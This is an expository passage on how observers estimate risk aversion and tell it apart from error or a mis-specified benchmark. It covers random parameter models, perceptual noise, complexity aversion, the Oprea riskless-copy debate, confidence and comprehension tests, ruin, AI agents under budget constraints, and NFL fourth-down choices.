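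Apesteguia and Ballester prove that the reversal occurs for both standard families of utility function whenever one gamble is riskier than the other and neither is better for everyone. The reversal creates two problems for estimation. First, the same behaviour can fit two levels of risk aversion. An agent that takes this gamble a third of the time could have an ω of 2 or of about 0.32. Second, the observer can detect risk aversion only up to a limit. With λ fixed at 1, the model can't explain an agent that takes the gamble only 10 per cent of the time.

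Their remedy is a *random parameter model*, which puts the randomness in ω instead of in the utilities. For each choice, the agent draws a value of ω from around its usual one and takes the gamble if the draw is below 0.19. Agents with a higher usual ω make such draws less often, so more risk-averse agents are always less likely to take the gamble. Apesteguia and Ballester applied both models to the 253 people in the 2008 Danish study of risk and patience. The estimate of ω was 0.66 with the random utility model and 0.75 with the random parameter model. Among the most risk-averse participants, the estimates were 1.46 and 1.87.

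Andersson and colleagues used a different correction, devised by Nathaniel Wilcox, which divides each difference in utility by the range of utilities on offer. This correction orders agents correctly on the Danish lists, but Apesteguia and Ballester show that it can fail for gambles with more than three outcomes.

The random parameter model has its own drawback, because it treats all inconsistency as variation in taste. No value of ω makes $5 better than $6, so the model assigns zero probability to a person carelessly taking the smaller sum. The observer must add a separate error rate to allow for such mistakes.

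*Random models for the joint treatment of risk and time preferences* (Apesteguía, Ballester and Gutiérrez, 2019) shows that when lotteries also differ in delay, an observer should not let utility curvature and the discount factor vary independently. If the two vary independently, the model predicts that sufficiently risk-averse agents will almost always choose an earlier lottery over a later one, however little the earlier one pays.

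### Simple rules and noisy perception

Errors can also follow a pattern. Suppose an agent always picks the option whose most likely payoff is highest. It takes the $5 over the gamble in the table, and would do so even if the prize were $6,000 instead of $60. An observer who fits a utility function to these choices will infer extreme risk aversion, although the agent has just ignored the less likely outcome.

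In *How Many Mechanisms?*, Seror (2026) tested whether people's choices follow a few rules of this kind. In the largest of three data sets, 686 people each made at least 400 choices between lotteries. For about 62 per cent of people, a few rules accounted for more of their choices than would be expected if they had followed a standard model of noisy choice with loss aversion and probability weighting. That share fell to 23 per cent in a stricter test that allowed for the particular lotteries each person saw, and the pattern was weaker in the other data sets. The evidence for such rules is therefore suggestive, but it casts doubt on the assumption that all errors are random.

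Mel Win Khaw, Ziang Li and Michael Woodford proposed in 2021 that people avoid small risks because they perceive amounts of money imprecisely. *Measuring Choice Difficulty* (Chambers, Masatlioglu and colleagues, 2026) places the proposal in a wider literature that models people as combining noisy signals about their options with prior expectations. In a simple version, an agent whose utility is linear in money compares a sure amount C with a probability p of winning X. It knows p exactly but gets only a noisy mental reading of each amount. On a logarithmic scale, the readings are right on average and have standard deviation ν.

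Because the agent can't fully trust a reading, it also considers what amounts are typical. If typical amounts have standard deviation σ on the same scale, Bayes' rule gives the reading a weight of

β = σ²/(σ² + ν²)

and gives the typical amount the remaining weight. This pulls both estimates towards the same typical amount and so brings them closer together. When the readings happen to be accurate, the agent estimates the ratio of prize to sure amount as (X/C)^β rather than X/C. It takes the gamble if

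p × (X/C)^β > 1

In the dollar gamble, C is the $1 that the agent keeps by declining and X is the $2 prize. With β = 0.7, the left-hand side is 0.6 × 2^0.7, or about 0.97, so the agent usually declines. It knows the odds and values every dollar equally, but it underestimates how much larger the prize is. Because the readings vary, it sometimes accepts the same offer. It declines more often than it accepts if β is below about 0.74, which requires ν to be at least 0.6 times σ.

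This explanation avoids the absurd predictions that Rabin derived from aversion to small risks, because the agent's choice depends only on the ratio of the amounts. With β = 0.7, the agent needs at least a 0.62 chance of doubling its money to take the gamble, whether it holds $1 or $1,000. At either stake, it accepts an even chance of winning if the prize is at least 2.7 times the sure amount.

This agent's typical choices match those of an agent that perceives amounts perfectly and has a utility of m^0.7. An observer could tell the two apart by making the amounts easier to perceive, which would lower ν and make the first agent less cautious but leave the second unchanged. Losses also help distinguish noisy perception from concave utility over total wealth. Given a choice between losing $1 for certain and an even chance of losing $2 or nothing, the agent with noisy perception underestimates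 the larger loss and takes the gamble, while an agent with concave utility would take the certain loss.

The agent's caution comes from a capability limit, even though it uses its readings sensibly. If its idea of typical amounts is accurate, no other way of using the readings would earn more money on average, but perceiving the amounts exactly would.

In this model, more perceptual noise makes choices both more random and more cautious. Random choices are still not a reliable sign that an agent's caution comes from a limit, because Chambers and colleagues prove that randomness is, in general, an unreliable guide to how well an agent understands a choice. For example, suppose accepting is worth $0.10 more than declining for nine offers in ten, and $5 less for the tenth. An agent that accepts everything is perfectly consistent and makes the better choice 90 per cent of the time, but it loses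 an average of $0.41 per offer compared with always declining. An agent that recognises and declines the bad offers but tosses a coin for the rest is more random and chooses correctly only 55 per cent of the time, yet it gains an average of $0.045 per offer.

### Aversion to complicated options

An agent may also avoid a gamble because the gamble is complicated. *Complexity Aversion* (Gu and Chan, 2024) models an agent that ranks options by expected utility minus a complexity cost. The cost depends on how finely the agent must divide the possible states of the world to track what the option pays. An option that pays the same in every state is the simplest.

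In their example, an investor considers three equally likely states of the economy. One plan pays 1, 3 or 4, depending on the state, and the other always pays 2. With linear utility, the first plan is worth 2.67 on average, but the investor chooses the second if the first plan's extra complexity reduces utility by more than 0.67. If the investor then learns that the economy is in the second state, the first plan pays 3 for certain, and the investor chooses it.

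Gu and Chan attribute the change to the first plan becoming less complex once the investor knows the state. This explanation depends on their assumption that the first plan had higher expected utility from the start. An investor with exponential utility and α above about 0.88 would make the same two choices without any penalty for complexity.

A small improvement to a gamble can distinguish the explanations better. Suppose one plan pays 1, 3 and 3 in the three states, and another pays 1, 3 and 3.01. The second is never worse, so an agent that likes money will not prefer the first, however risk-averse it is. But the second plan has three distinct payoffs to track instead of two, and under Gu and Chan's model the burden of tracking the third can outweigh the extra 0.01, so the agent may choose the first plan.

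Principi (2026), in *A distance-based theory of lottery complexity*, measures a gamble's complexity by how well a single sure amount can approximate it. If the distance between two payoffs is the difference in money, complexity is the average distance of the payoffs from their median. The agent subtracts λ times this complexity from expected utility, where λ now measures its aversion to complexity. In the dollar gamble, the median final amount is $2, and the average distance from it is $0.80. With linear utility, the gamble is worth 1.2 − 0.8λ, so the agent keeps its dollar if λ is above 0.25.

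With linear utility and this measure of distance, complexity aversion is indistinguishable from a familiar kind of risk aversion. The agent's value for any gamble equals (1 − λ) times its average payoff plus λ times the average of the worst half of its outcomes. In the dollar gamble, the worst half averages $0.40, so this formula also gives 1.2 − 0.8λ. For λ between 0 and 1, the formula is a coherent risk measure, so it is also equivalent to a worst-case belief. If λ is above 1, the agent would rather have nothing than a free even chance of winning $2, which risk aversion can't explain. Principi shows that ruling out such choices requires limits on λ that depend on the utility function.

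This measure is close to a measure of risk. An even chance of winning or losing $100 counts as far more complex than a lottery with a hundred different payoffs between a 50-cent loss and a 50-cent gain, although most people would probably find the first easier to understand. In an alternative model by the economist Indira Puri, the cost depends on the number of possible outcomes, so the second lottery is more complex. The models also make different predictions when the observer raises the stakes of a gamble with two outcomes, because Principi's complexity cost grows in proportion to the payoffs while Puri's stays the same.

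Principi describes complexity aversion as a cognitive component of risk aversion, while Gu and Chan describe an agent that may know of a better option but lacks the cognitive resources to choose it. Neither formula shows whether the agent avoids complexity because it dislikes it or because its cognitive resources are limited. If the agent declines a gamble because the gamble is hard to evaluate, calculating the gamble's value for the agent should make it more attractive. If the agent dislikes complicated options in themselves, this help may change nothing. Gu and Chan cite an experiment by Peter Moffatt and colleagues in which complexity aversion fell over successive rounds. This is consistent with practice making the options easier to evaluate, though people may also dislike complicated options less once they are familiar.

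Both models treat every sure amount as perfectly simple to evaluate, so they can't describe how an agent reacts to a riskless copy of a gamble, which pays a guaranteed amount but is as hard to evaluate as the gamble. Experiments with riskless copies can show whether people also undervalue complicated options that carry no risk.

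## Testing for error with riskless tasks, comprehension checks and confidence reports

If people misvalue a riskless copy of a gamble in the same way as the gamble, risk can't explain how they value the copy, and it may not explain how they value the gamble either. Economists disagree about whether this comparison works as a test of error, and about two alternatives: checking whether people understand the task and asking how confident they are in their choices.

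### Valuing a gamble and its riskless copy

*Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) described each gamble as 100 boxes of money. In one case, 10 boxes held $25 and 90 held nothing. Participants facing the gamble received the contents of one box picked at random, so they had a 10 per cent chance of $25. The riskless copy paid them one hundredth of the total in all the boxes, which was $2.50 for certain.

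People stated their valuations in a *price list*, a choice list in which the alternative to the boxes is a sure amount that rises by $1 from row to row. The row where someone switches to the sure amount shows roughly what the boxes are worth to them. Each person valued 12 gambles and their copies. Five gambles offered chances of winning $25 that ranged from 10 to 90 per cent, and five carried the same chances of losing $25. The other two measured loss aversion through the size of the possible win needed to make up for an even chance of losing $10 or $15. Oprea ran the main version online with 184 of the 673 participants.

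With gambles, those 184 people behaved much as others had in earlier experiments. They valued small chances of winning at more than the average payoff and large chances at less. With losses their attitude to risk reversed, and they gave up more than the average loss to avoid a small chance of losing but less to avoid a large one. Tversky and Kahneman called this the *fourfold pattern*, and it is central evidence for their *prospect theory*, which combines loss aversion with a tendency to overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones.

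On average, the fourfold pattern was 97 per cent as strong in the riskless copies as in the gambles, and loss aversion was 80 per cent as strong. People who strayed further from the average payoff when valuing gambles also tended to stray further when valuing copies, with a correlation of 0.68 for the size of these departures and 0.62 for departures in the direction that prospect theory predicts. Only 14 per cent of people showed the pattern in gambles but not in copies.

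A risk preference can't justify valuing the riskless copy at anything other than $2.50. Suppose someone values it at $6. They will choose it over a sure $5 and receive only $2.50. Both amounts are certain, so neither the curvature of their utility function nor probability weighting can justify the choice. If they want more money, they have made an error. We can't tell from the choice alone why they made it. They may have mistaken the copy for a gamble and applied a genuine risk preference to the wrong task.

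Oprea concludes that much of the behaviour behind prospect theory is a response to the difficulty of valuing gambles, and suggests that people avoid the effort of setting up the problem at all. Hard arithmetic does not seem to be the main difficulty, because the results barely changed with 4 boxes instead of 100. In a version with university students and five times the stakes, the fourfold pattern was weaker in both the gambles and their riskless copies. Loss aversion in the copies fell to 54 per cent of its strength in the gambles.

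### Confusion and noise

Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu reanalysed Oprea's data in 2025, and Simonsohn summarises their criticism on Data Colada, a blog about research methods. Participants answered four multiple-choice questions about how an example gamble would pay and four about its copy, and 75 per cent got at least one wrong. Among the 25 per cent who got them all right, the median valuation of the copies matched their true value, while the median valuation of the gambles still followed prospect theory.

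The critics also counted people who made dominated valuations, such as valuing a 10 per cent chance of $25 more than a 90 per cent chance, which no risk preference can justify. In Oprea's experiments, 21 per cent of participants did this, compared with about 3 per cent in the earlier studies the critics examined. Even among those who had answered every question correctly, the rate was 12.4 per cent, higher than the overall rate in any of the earlier studies.

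Confusion could make people value copies like gambles in two ways. Some people may have mistaken the copies for gambles. Others may have answered carelessly, and careless answers in a price list tend towards the middle, as they do in other choice lists.

Suppose a fifth of participants pick a row at random from a list that runs from $0 to $25, and the rest value everything at its average payoff. The random answers average $12.50, so the mean valuation of a 10 per cent chance of $25 is

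0.8 × $2.50 + 0.2 × $12.50 = $4.50

The mean for a 90 per cent chance is $20.50, or $2 too low. Losses produce the reverse errors, so the group shows the fourfold pattern even though nobody in it is risk-averse or risk-seeking. Noise of this kind can also produce a correlation between gambles and copies, because more careful people are closer to the average payoff in both.

Asking people to choose directly between $2.50 and a 10 per cent chance of $25 avoids this problem, because random answers then produce an even split. In Wu's experiment with such choices, participants took more risks when a gain was unlikely than when it was likely, but only half took the 10 per cent chance. With riskless copies of these choices, their answers did not depend on the percentage in this way.

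### Means, medians and training questions

In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) argues that the result for the careful quarter depends on using the median. That group's mean valuation of the copies still departed from the true value in the direction prospect theory predicts in every gain, loss and loss-aversion task he checked. About three-quarters of all departures were in that direction, and valuations of gambles and copies remained strongly correlated.

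Both sides can be right about these figures. In the example where a fifth of people answer at random, the median valuation is exactly correct but the mean is $2 off. The direction of the departures does not settle the matter, because for chances of 10, 25, 75 and 90 per cent, random answers would depart in the same direction about 82 per cent of the time.

Oprea accepts that random answers can produce the pattern, and says that riskless copies are meant to detect this. If people answer carelessly because valuing a gamble takes effort, their valuations don't reveal their risk preferences. The remaining disagreement is about how common such behaviour was in the experiments that originally supported prospect theory. Simonsohn argues that we can't learn this from an unusually confusing experiment, and his best evidence that the experiment was confusing is the rate of dominated valuations. Oprea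 left a full response for later, but cited work by Ferdinand Vieider that found similar behaviour with gambles and riskless copies even though dominated choices were rare.

The comprehension questions are also poor evidence that people remained confused. Oprea designed them to teach. Participants had no incentive to answer correctly the first time, and they had to correct each mistake before moving on. The share making a mistake about the copies fell by more than half as the questions went on. Only 12 per cent of all errors both occurred on the last question and suggested that someone had mistaken one task for the other.

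People who made more errors on these questions also departed further from the average payoff in both tasks. If the errors measured only a tendency to mistake copies for gambles, they should not predict behaviour in the gambles. The result therefore counts against this confusion as the whole explanation, but carelessness would also produce it.

Data Colada and Oprea have both tried to estimate real risk preference by subtracting each person's departures in the riskless copies from their departures in the gambles. Data Colada emphasises that people with perfect comprehension scores still show the pattern prospect theory predicts after the subtraction, while Oprea emphasises that the remainder is small. The method works only if people know which task they are doing, because someone who mistook the copies for gambles and applied the same real risk preference to both would appear to have none.

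### Whether an error can also be a risk preference

In *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, Wakker (2025) accepts that riskless tasks can produce these patterns but rejects what Oprea infers from them. Kahneman and Tversky never claimed that the patterns were rational or confined to risk. They derived the patterns partly from general features of perception, such as people's tendency to notice changes more than absolute levels, so finding the same patterns in riskless tasks supports their theory. Wakker adds that risk preferences remain risk preferences even if they share properties with other preferences.

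Part of the dispute is over the meaning of "preference". Oprea uses the word only for a ranking that reflects a person's welfare, while economists often use it for whatever ranking a person's choices reveal. Under the economists' definition, someone who regularly takes a sure $20 over a 90 per cent chance of $25 has a risk-averse preference, even if a mental shortcut produced it. Oprea's definition also requires that they would still want the $20 after thinking it through. His reply narrows the disagreement by presenting his results as support for one of two long-standing interpretations of prospect theory, that it describes mental shortcuts rather than considered tastes.

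### Three kinds of failure

In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) evaluate tests for error. They call a choice *improvable* if a planner with the same information and the person's own objectives, but a perfect ability to optimise, would choose differently. An improvable choice can still be sensible, since someone may use a quick rule to save effort even though a planner who could calculate without effort would do better.

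They distinguish three kinds of failure:

- *Characterisation failure* is misunderstanding which options are available or what they lead to. An agent that has the odds wrong suffers from it.
- *Judgment failure* is applying an objective that differs from one's true one.
- *Optimisation failure* is failing to find or choose the best option by one's own objective, even with the facts right.

Bernheim and colleagues doubt that anyone can prove a judgment failure. Suppose a critic says that people who drink sugary drinks care too little about their health. Showing that these people don't know the risks would establish a characterisation failure instead. If they know all the consequences and still think the drinks are worth it, no further fact can show that their objective is wrong. The tests therefore look for the other two kinds of failure.

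### Three tests that disagree

Across seven experiments, more than 4,000 people made over 74,000 decisions. Most of the analysis concerns two patterns in risky choice. One is aversion to small risks, which Rabin argued expected-utility theory explains badly. The other is the *common ratio effect*, a change in people's choices when both options' chances of winning fall by the same proportion.

Suppose someone prefers $23 for certain to an 80 per cent chance of $30. Now multiply both chances by 0.2, so that the choice is between a 20 per cent chance of $23 and a 16 per cent chance of $30. If we set the utility of nothing to zero, the first preference means that

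u(23) > 0.8 × u(30)

Multiplying both sides by 0.2 gives 0.2 × u(23) > 0.16 × u(30), so an expected-utility maximiser must choose the $23 option again. In practice, many people switch to the $30 option.

In the experiments, each option was a bag of coloured tickets, and people would receive the amount on one ticket drawn at random. The sure amount was $1 above the gamble's average payoff in half the tasks and $1 below it in the other half. A risk-neutral person would therefore choose the safer option half the time. In the riskless versions, every ticket in a bag paid the same amount, which people sometimes had to work out from a formula. For example, a bag paid 0.8 × $30 for certain instead of offering an 80 per cent chance of $30.

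Bernheim and colleagues used these tasks to compare three tests. In the first, people filled in a table with the odds and payment for each ticket colour, and a wrong entry counted as a sign of error. In the second, people rated their confidence in each choice from 0 to 100, and a low rating counted as a sign of error. The third, *pattern matching*, which Oprea used, attributes a pattern in risky choices to error if the same pattern appears in riskless ones.

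| Test | Share choosing the safer option | Common ratio effect, in percentage points | What the test implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension tables | 75% with a correct table, 67% with errors | 15 with a correct table, 8 with errors | Neither pattern comes from error |
| Confidence reports | 78% at 50 or above, 43% below 50 | 19 at 50 or above, −15 below 50 | People who don't show the patterns are in error |
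| Pattern matching | 76% in risky tasks, 64% in riskless ones | 17 in risky tasks, 14 in riskless ones | Both patterns come from error |

Observers who relied on different tests would therefore reach different conclusions. The comprehension tables are the most direct test, but they miss many errors. In the riskless tasks, where one bag pays more than the other, about a quarter of the wrong choices came from people who had filled in the table correctly and so knew what every ticket paid. Risky tasks leave more room for errors that a table of odds and payments wouldn't reveal.

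### Why low confidence need not mean error

It seems reasonable to treat low confidence as a sign that someone may have chosen badly, although a person who has thought carefully and taken a gamble may report low confidence simply because the gamble might not pay. Psychologists have found that confidence often predicts accuracy in perceptual tasks, and in the riskless tasks it was strongly related to choosing the larger amount.

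To find out what people meant, Bernheim and colleagues asked 600 new participants to rate eight possible reasons for being less than fully confident. Four of the reasons, such as not understanding the options or using an unreliable shortcut, imply that the person thinks the choice could be better. The other four, such as being nearly indifferent or choosing an option with an uncertain result, do not.

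In the risky tasks, people gave the top rating to a reason of the first kind, which implies a possible error, for only 22 per cent of choices, and to one of the second kind for 87 per cent. The total exceeds 100 per cent because of ties. The riskiness of the chosen option was a top reason for half of the choices. This probably explains why the confidence test made risk-averse choices look sound, because people who took the sure amount had less to be unsure about. In the riskless tasks, reasons that imply a possible error were much more common, at 52 per cent.

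A more precise question might avoid the problem. Enke and Graeber's *Note on When are Decisions Improvable* defines *cognitive uncertainty* as uncertainty about which decision is best in advance, given one's preferences. This excludes doubt about how a gamble will turn out, but it can include doubt about the preferences themselves. Bernheim and colleagues gave 349 people a question worded this way, along with a comprehension check. The share of risky choices explained by reasons that imply a possible error rose to 38 per cent, but the other reasons still received a top rating for 81 per cent of risky choices.

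People may also misreport their reasons. Bernheim and colleagues tried to limit this by giving participants an example of each reason and testing whether they could classify new examples, and 83 per cent passed. An observer who distrusts the reported reasons can't rule out the innocent ones for low confidence, so still can't treat low confidence as a sign of error.

### What happens when people know there is no risk

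The comprehension tables also show who mistook a riskless task for a risky one, because those people entered different payments for the tickets in a bag. When people filled in the table before choosing, they made this mistake in 12 per cent of the riskless tasks. In those tasks, they chose the apparently safer option 71 per cent of the time and showed a common ratio effect of 23 percentage points. In the other riskless tasks, the figures were 53 per cent and 4 points, close to what they would be if people always chose the larger amount.

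Bernheim and colleagues also tried to prevent the confusion. Some participants filled in the tables before each choice instead of after making all their choices. Others saw a prominent reminder that the task involved no risk. Another 1,200 people did tasks modelled on Oprea's, in which they received either the amount on one ticket or the total of all the tickets divided by 100.

| Version | Safer option, risky | Safer option, riskless | Common ratio effect, risky | Common ratio effect, riskless |
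|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tables after all choices | 76% | 64% | 17 | 14 |
| Tables before each choice | 74% | 55% | 15 | 6 |
| Reminder of no risk | 77% | 56% | 14 | 8 |
| Oprea's format | 78% | 60% | 14 | 4 |
| Oprea's format with reminder | 76% | 53% | 10 | 2 |

The patterns remain strong in the risky tasks in every row but nearly disappear from the riskless tasks in the last row. People in that version still chose the smaller amount 27 per cent of the time, but their mistakes no longer resembled risk aversion.

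This experiment also bears on Oprea's suggestion that errors on comprehension questions reflect low effort. If they do, people who made errors should show more of the patterns in risky tasks too. But people who answered every question correctly chose the safer option in 81 per cent of risky tasks, compared with 75 per cent for everyone else. In the riskless tasks, those who answered every question correctly chose it 49 per cent of the time and showed no common ratio effect. Oprea found the opposite relationship in his gambles. The format may explain the difference, because careless answers push valuations in a price list towards the fourfold pattern but push choices between two options towards an even split.

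Confusion does not explain everything. In another experiment, 375 people had to calculate any payment given as a formula before choosing. When the second bag paid more by their own calculations, they chose it 93 per cent of the time if only the first bag's payment was a formula, but 84 per cent of the time if only the second bag's was. Some people apparently doubted their arithmetic and preferred an amount they did not have to calculate. The evidence for this effect is modest, because it almost vanished when the first bag paid more. If the effect is real, people can show something like risk aversion in a riskless task because they see their own calculation as a risk. In a real gamble, such a person could make the same error-free choices as anyone else who dislikes risk.

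Others may understand that a task is riskless but use their feelings about gambles as a shortcut to avoid the calculation. They would then get the riskless copy wrong while expressing a real preference in the gamble. In the experiment with the reminder and separate blocks of tasks, participants' descriptions of their methods also suggest that they approached the two kinds of task differently. 82 per cent said they had done calculations in the riskless tasks and 48 per cent in the risky ones. In Oprea's main experiment, 75 per cent had said that they used the same or mostly similar strategies for both.

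### Gaps in the evidence

Bernheim and colleagues' results weaken the case that aversion to small risks and the common ratio effect are errors, but leave some of Oprea's findings untested. None of the gambles in their study could lose money, so the results provide no evidence about loss aversion or the loss half of the fourfold pattern. The study also used choices between two options, so it can't show how much noise distorts valuations in a price list. Wakker expects that an experiment with suitable incentives and clear instructions would find prospect theory's patterns in riskless copies of gambles, but notes that Wu's first attempt did not.

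None of the tests can show that a choice is free of error. When people chose between the same gamble and each of the two sure amounts, they contradicted themselves 6 per cent of the time, taking the gamble over the higher amount but refusing it for the lower one. These people may have been nearly indifferent, but some may have chosen badly, and the comprehension tables flagged only a quarter of the cases. Bernheim and colleagues suggest asking people whether they understood the options instead of how confident they feel overall, but have not yet tested whether this works better.

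A riskless copy also can't reveal errors that occur only when there is risk. Oprea cites experiments by Alejandro Martínez-Marquina and colleagues in which people reasoned worse about a problem with uncertain outcomes than about an equivalent problem without uncertainty. An agent might therefore work out that 0.6 × $2 is more than $1, take the riskless copy of the dollar gamble, and still refuse the gamble itself because it reasons badly about chance.

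## When the benchmark policy is wrong

An agent can understand its options, calculate correctly and still depart from the benchmark policy, because the observer computed that policy for a different problem. The observer's mistake about the agent's objective, options, horizon or environment can then look like a trait of the agent. Suppose the agent in the running example has no dollar to stake. It will refuse the gamble at any odds, and an observer who thinks it had a choice will infer unlimited risk aversion. Offering it a guaranteed $2 for $1 would expose the mistake, because the agent would have to refuse that too.

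### Ruin

Now suppose the agent has the dollar, but a loss would end its chance of future contracts worth V dollars. The current contract earns $0.20 on average, but accepting it carries a 0.4 chance of losing V. A risk-neutral agent therefore declines if V is above $0.50, because 0.4V is then more than $0.20.

At other chances of success p, this agent accepts if 2p − 1 is at least (1 − p)V, so its decision threshold is

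p* = (1 + V)/(2 + V)

An agent with exponential utility and no future contracts has the same threshold if α = ln(1 + V). An observer who overlooks future contracts worth $1 will therefore estimate a risk-neutral agent's α at 0.69, and varying the odds will not reveal the error.

Ruin explains the refusal only if the agent expects better contracts later. If all future contracts were identical to this one, an agent that accepted each until its first loss would expect at most $0.50 in total (0.20 + 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.6² × 0.20 + …).

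The observer can test for ruin by announcing that this is the last contract, or that a loss won't affect later ones. The observer can also raise the stakes, provided V stays the same. At ten times the stakes, the expected gain is $2 and the expected loss of future contracts is still $0.40, so the risk-neutral agent accepts, while the agent with α = 0.69 becomes more cautious. The danger here depends on the agent's own choice, unlike a fixed outside chance that the contracts stop, which would act like discounting.

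### Survival pressure in AI agents

*Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies a more general version of this problem. The agent starts with a budget, adds each reward or loss to it, and must stop for good if the budget reaches zero. It maximises its expected total reward over a fixed number of steps, so it has no built-in attitude to risk. But it can never lose more than its remaining budget, which encourages gambling, and it earns nothing after it stops, which encourages caution.

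In their main example, an AI assistant's budget is a user's accumulated satisfaction, and the user leaves when it runs out.

| Action | Change in satisfaction | Average change | Average change with a budget of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | +1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Give a moderate answer | +10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
| Give a very detailed answer | +10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

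With one exchange left and a budget of 10, the assistant gives the very detailed answer, because it can lose only 10 of the possible 100. With a low budget and a long conversation ahead, it asks for more detail to keep the user from leaving. Once the budget is above 20 and the conversation is long enough, it gives the moderate answer, which has the highest average.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove similar results for the general model. With a large enough budget, the agent always picks the action with the highest average reward. With a small budget, it may pick the action most likely to keep it going when many steps remain, or the one with the largest possible gain when the end is near. They call these choices risk-averse and risk-seeking, but note that the terms don't have their usual meaning, since the agent's utility is linear throughout.

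Changing the size of the worst loss would reveal the cap. If the very detailed answer could lead to a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, the assistant with a budget of 10 would still choose it, whereas an agent that bore the whole loss would not. For the same reason, Jarne Ornia and colleagues conclude that a designer can't discourage such outcomes by penalising them and must reward safer alternatives instead.

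They also gave a small problem to five language models. The model starts with $1 and in each round chooses between a sure $1 and an even chance of winning or losing $10. The game ends if it runs out of money. With three rounds to play, the expected final amount is $6.88 if the model starts with the gamble and $6.50 if it starts with the sure dollar. Three reasoning models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3) chose the gamble when told to think at length, but the sure dollar when told to think as little as possible. Two models without extended reasoning chose the sure dollar. With ten rounds to play, the sure dollar is the better first choice, and all five models chose it.

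The gamble was the right choice because the prompt told the models to maximise expected returns, and the cap on losses raised the gamble's expected return above the sure dollar. An observer who ignored the cap would compare average payoffs of $0 for the gamble and $1 for the sure option, and wrongly conclude that the models that gambled loved risk. The models that took the sure dollar may have missed the cap. Jarne Ornia and colleagues present this test as a qualitative illustration, so it can't show how often models behave this way.

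### Effort, other holdings and information

If the hidden cost of a contract is the effort it takes, the observer could offer the agent a fixed wage for attempting the task, whatever the result. The lowest wage the agent accepts would measure that cost. The observer could also let the agent bet on someone else's attempt at the same odds. An agent that declined the contract only because of the effort would accept the bet.

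The agent's other holdings can exaggerate or hide its risk aversion. Suppose an agent with α = 0.2 already stands to win $2 if the task succeeds and lose $2 if it fails. The new contract adds to this risk, so the chance of success the agent requires before accepting rises from 0.55 to 0.73. An observer who doesn't know about the existing position will estimate α at 1.0, five times its true value. If the existing position were reversed, the contract would act as insurance, and the agent would accept at any chance above 0.35 and appear risk-seeking.

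Offering the agent the same odds and stakes on an unrelated event would reveal this, because unrelated holdings don't affect choices under exponential utility. With other utility functions, the observer also needs to know the agent's total wealth. For example, an agent with logarithmic utility refuses the original gamble if it has $2 but accepts it if it has $10.

An agent may also take a contract that loses money on average to learn what it can do. Suppose it thinks there is a 0.4 chance that it can always do a certain kind of task and a 0.6 chance that it never can. One contract loses $0.20 on average. If a second contract will follow, the agent can accept it after a success and decline it after a failure, which adds 0.4 × $1 = $0.40 to the value of the first. The first contract is then worth $0.20, although an observer who considered it alone would think the agent was overconfident or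 risk-seeking.

Waiting for information can also justify refusal. If the offer at 0.6 will stay open until the agent finds out whether it would succeed, waiting is worth 0.6 × $1, or $0.60, while accepting now is worth $0.20. The observer can remove both effects by making the offer final and telling the agent that no similar contract will follow.

### When only winning matters

In some problems only two results matter, such as winning or losing a match. If P is the chance of winning, expected utility is

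P × u(win) + (1 − P) × u(loss) = u(loss) + P × (u(win) − u(loss))

If the only outcomes are winning and losing, anyone who prefers winning and maximises expected utility will maximise the probability of winning. The curvature of their utility function makes no difference, because a straight line can pass through any two points. Caution that lowers the chance of winning therefore can't be risk aversion over the result.

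An agent that cares only about winning may sensibly avoid risk in things that help it win. An American football team that trails by two points near the end of a game should prefer a certain three points to a three-sevenths chance of seven. Both options average three points, but the certain three are more likely to win the game. An observer who thought the team was trying to maximize points would mistake this choice for risk aversion.

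### Fourth downs in American football

A football team has four plays, called downs, to advance the ball ten yards. On fourth down it usually kicks, either trying a field goal for three points or punting the ball far from its own goal line. It can instead "go for it" by trying to gain the remaining yards, but if it fails, the opponent takes over from there.

In *Do Firms Maximize?*, Romer (2005) compared the choices of National Football League teams with a benchmark that he estimated from the first quarters of 732 games, when the score and the clock should matter least. He defined the value of a situation as the number of points by which an average team can expect to outscore an equal opponent from then on. This equals the net points scored before the next situation plus the value of that situation, or minus it if the opponent then has the ball. He estimated the values of 101 situations together.

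Romer then valued kicks by their actual results. Teams went for it on fourth down too rarely for him to value that option the same way, so he used the results of third-down plays instead. Going for it was better on average on 1,068 fourth downs, but teams kicked on 959 of them. They went for it on only 9 of the 1,604 fourth downs where kicking was better.

Teams were especially cautious two yards from the opponent's goal line, where they chose to kick a field goal all nine times. A kick from there is almost certain to score three points, while trying for a touchdown has about a three-sevenths chance of scoring seven. The average scores are about equal, but a failed touchdown attempt leaves the opponent in a very poor position. By Romer's estimates, a team should try for the touchdown if its chance of success is above 18 per cent, and doing so raises its chance of winning the match by about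 three percentage points.

The benchmark treats every point as equally valuable, so Romer checked whether a sensible team would prefer the safer three points. He combined first-half scores from pairs of games to estimate how early points affect the result. Three extra points raised the chance of winning by 6.8 percentage points and seven raised it by 16.2, or 2.4 times as much. Since seven is only 2.33 times three, a team that wants to win has no reason to avoid this risk. Teams were also too cautious when they were behind, even though a trailing team should welcome risk in points.

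### Coaches' aims and errors in the estimates

Romer suggests two explanations for the caution. Coaches, owners or fans may dislike seeing the chance of winning fall during a match, or coaches may want to win but rely on intuition that misleads them. The first explanation requires the dislike to be strong. In one common situation, a punt gives a 51 per cent chance of winning. Going for it gives 53.3 per cent overall, with 57 per cent after a success and 47 per cent after a failure. To be indifferent between the two, a coach must give a fall from 51 per cent about three times as much weight as an equal rise.

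Coaches may also worry about their jobs. Notre Dame Magazine's *Far Afield* quotes the writer Michael Lewis, who called going for it "a risky career move" because it insults coaches who do things the traditional way. Even a slight worry could be enough to make a coach punt. In the situation above, a coach who goes for it has a 19 per cent chance (0.36 × 0.53) of failing and then losing the match. He will punt if avoiding blame for such a loss is worth more to him than about 12 per cent of a win. The two-outcome principle does not apply to him, because he cares about how he loses as well as whether he does. Comparing coaches who have secure jobs with those who don't would help test this explanation.

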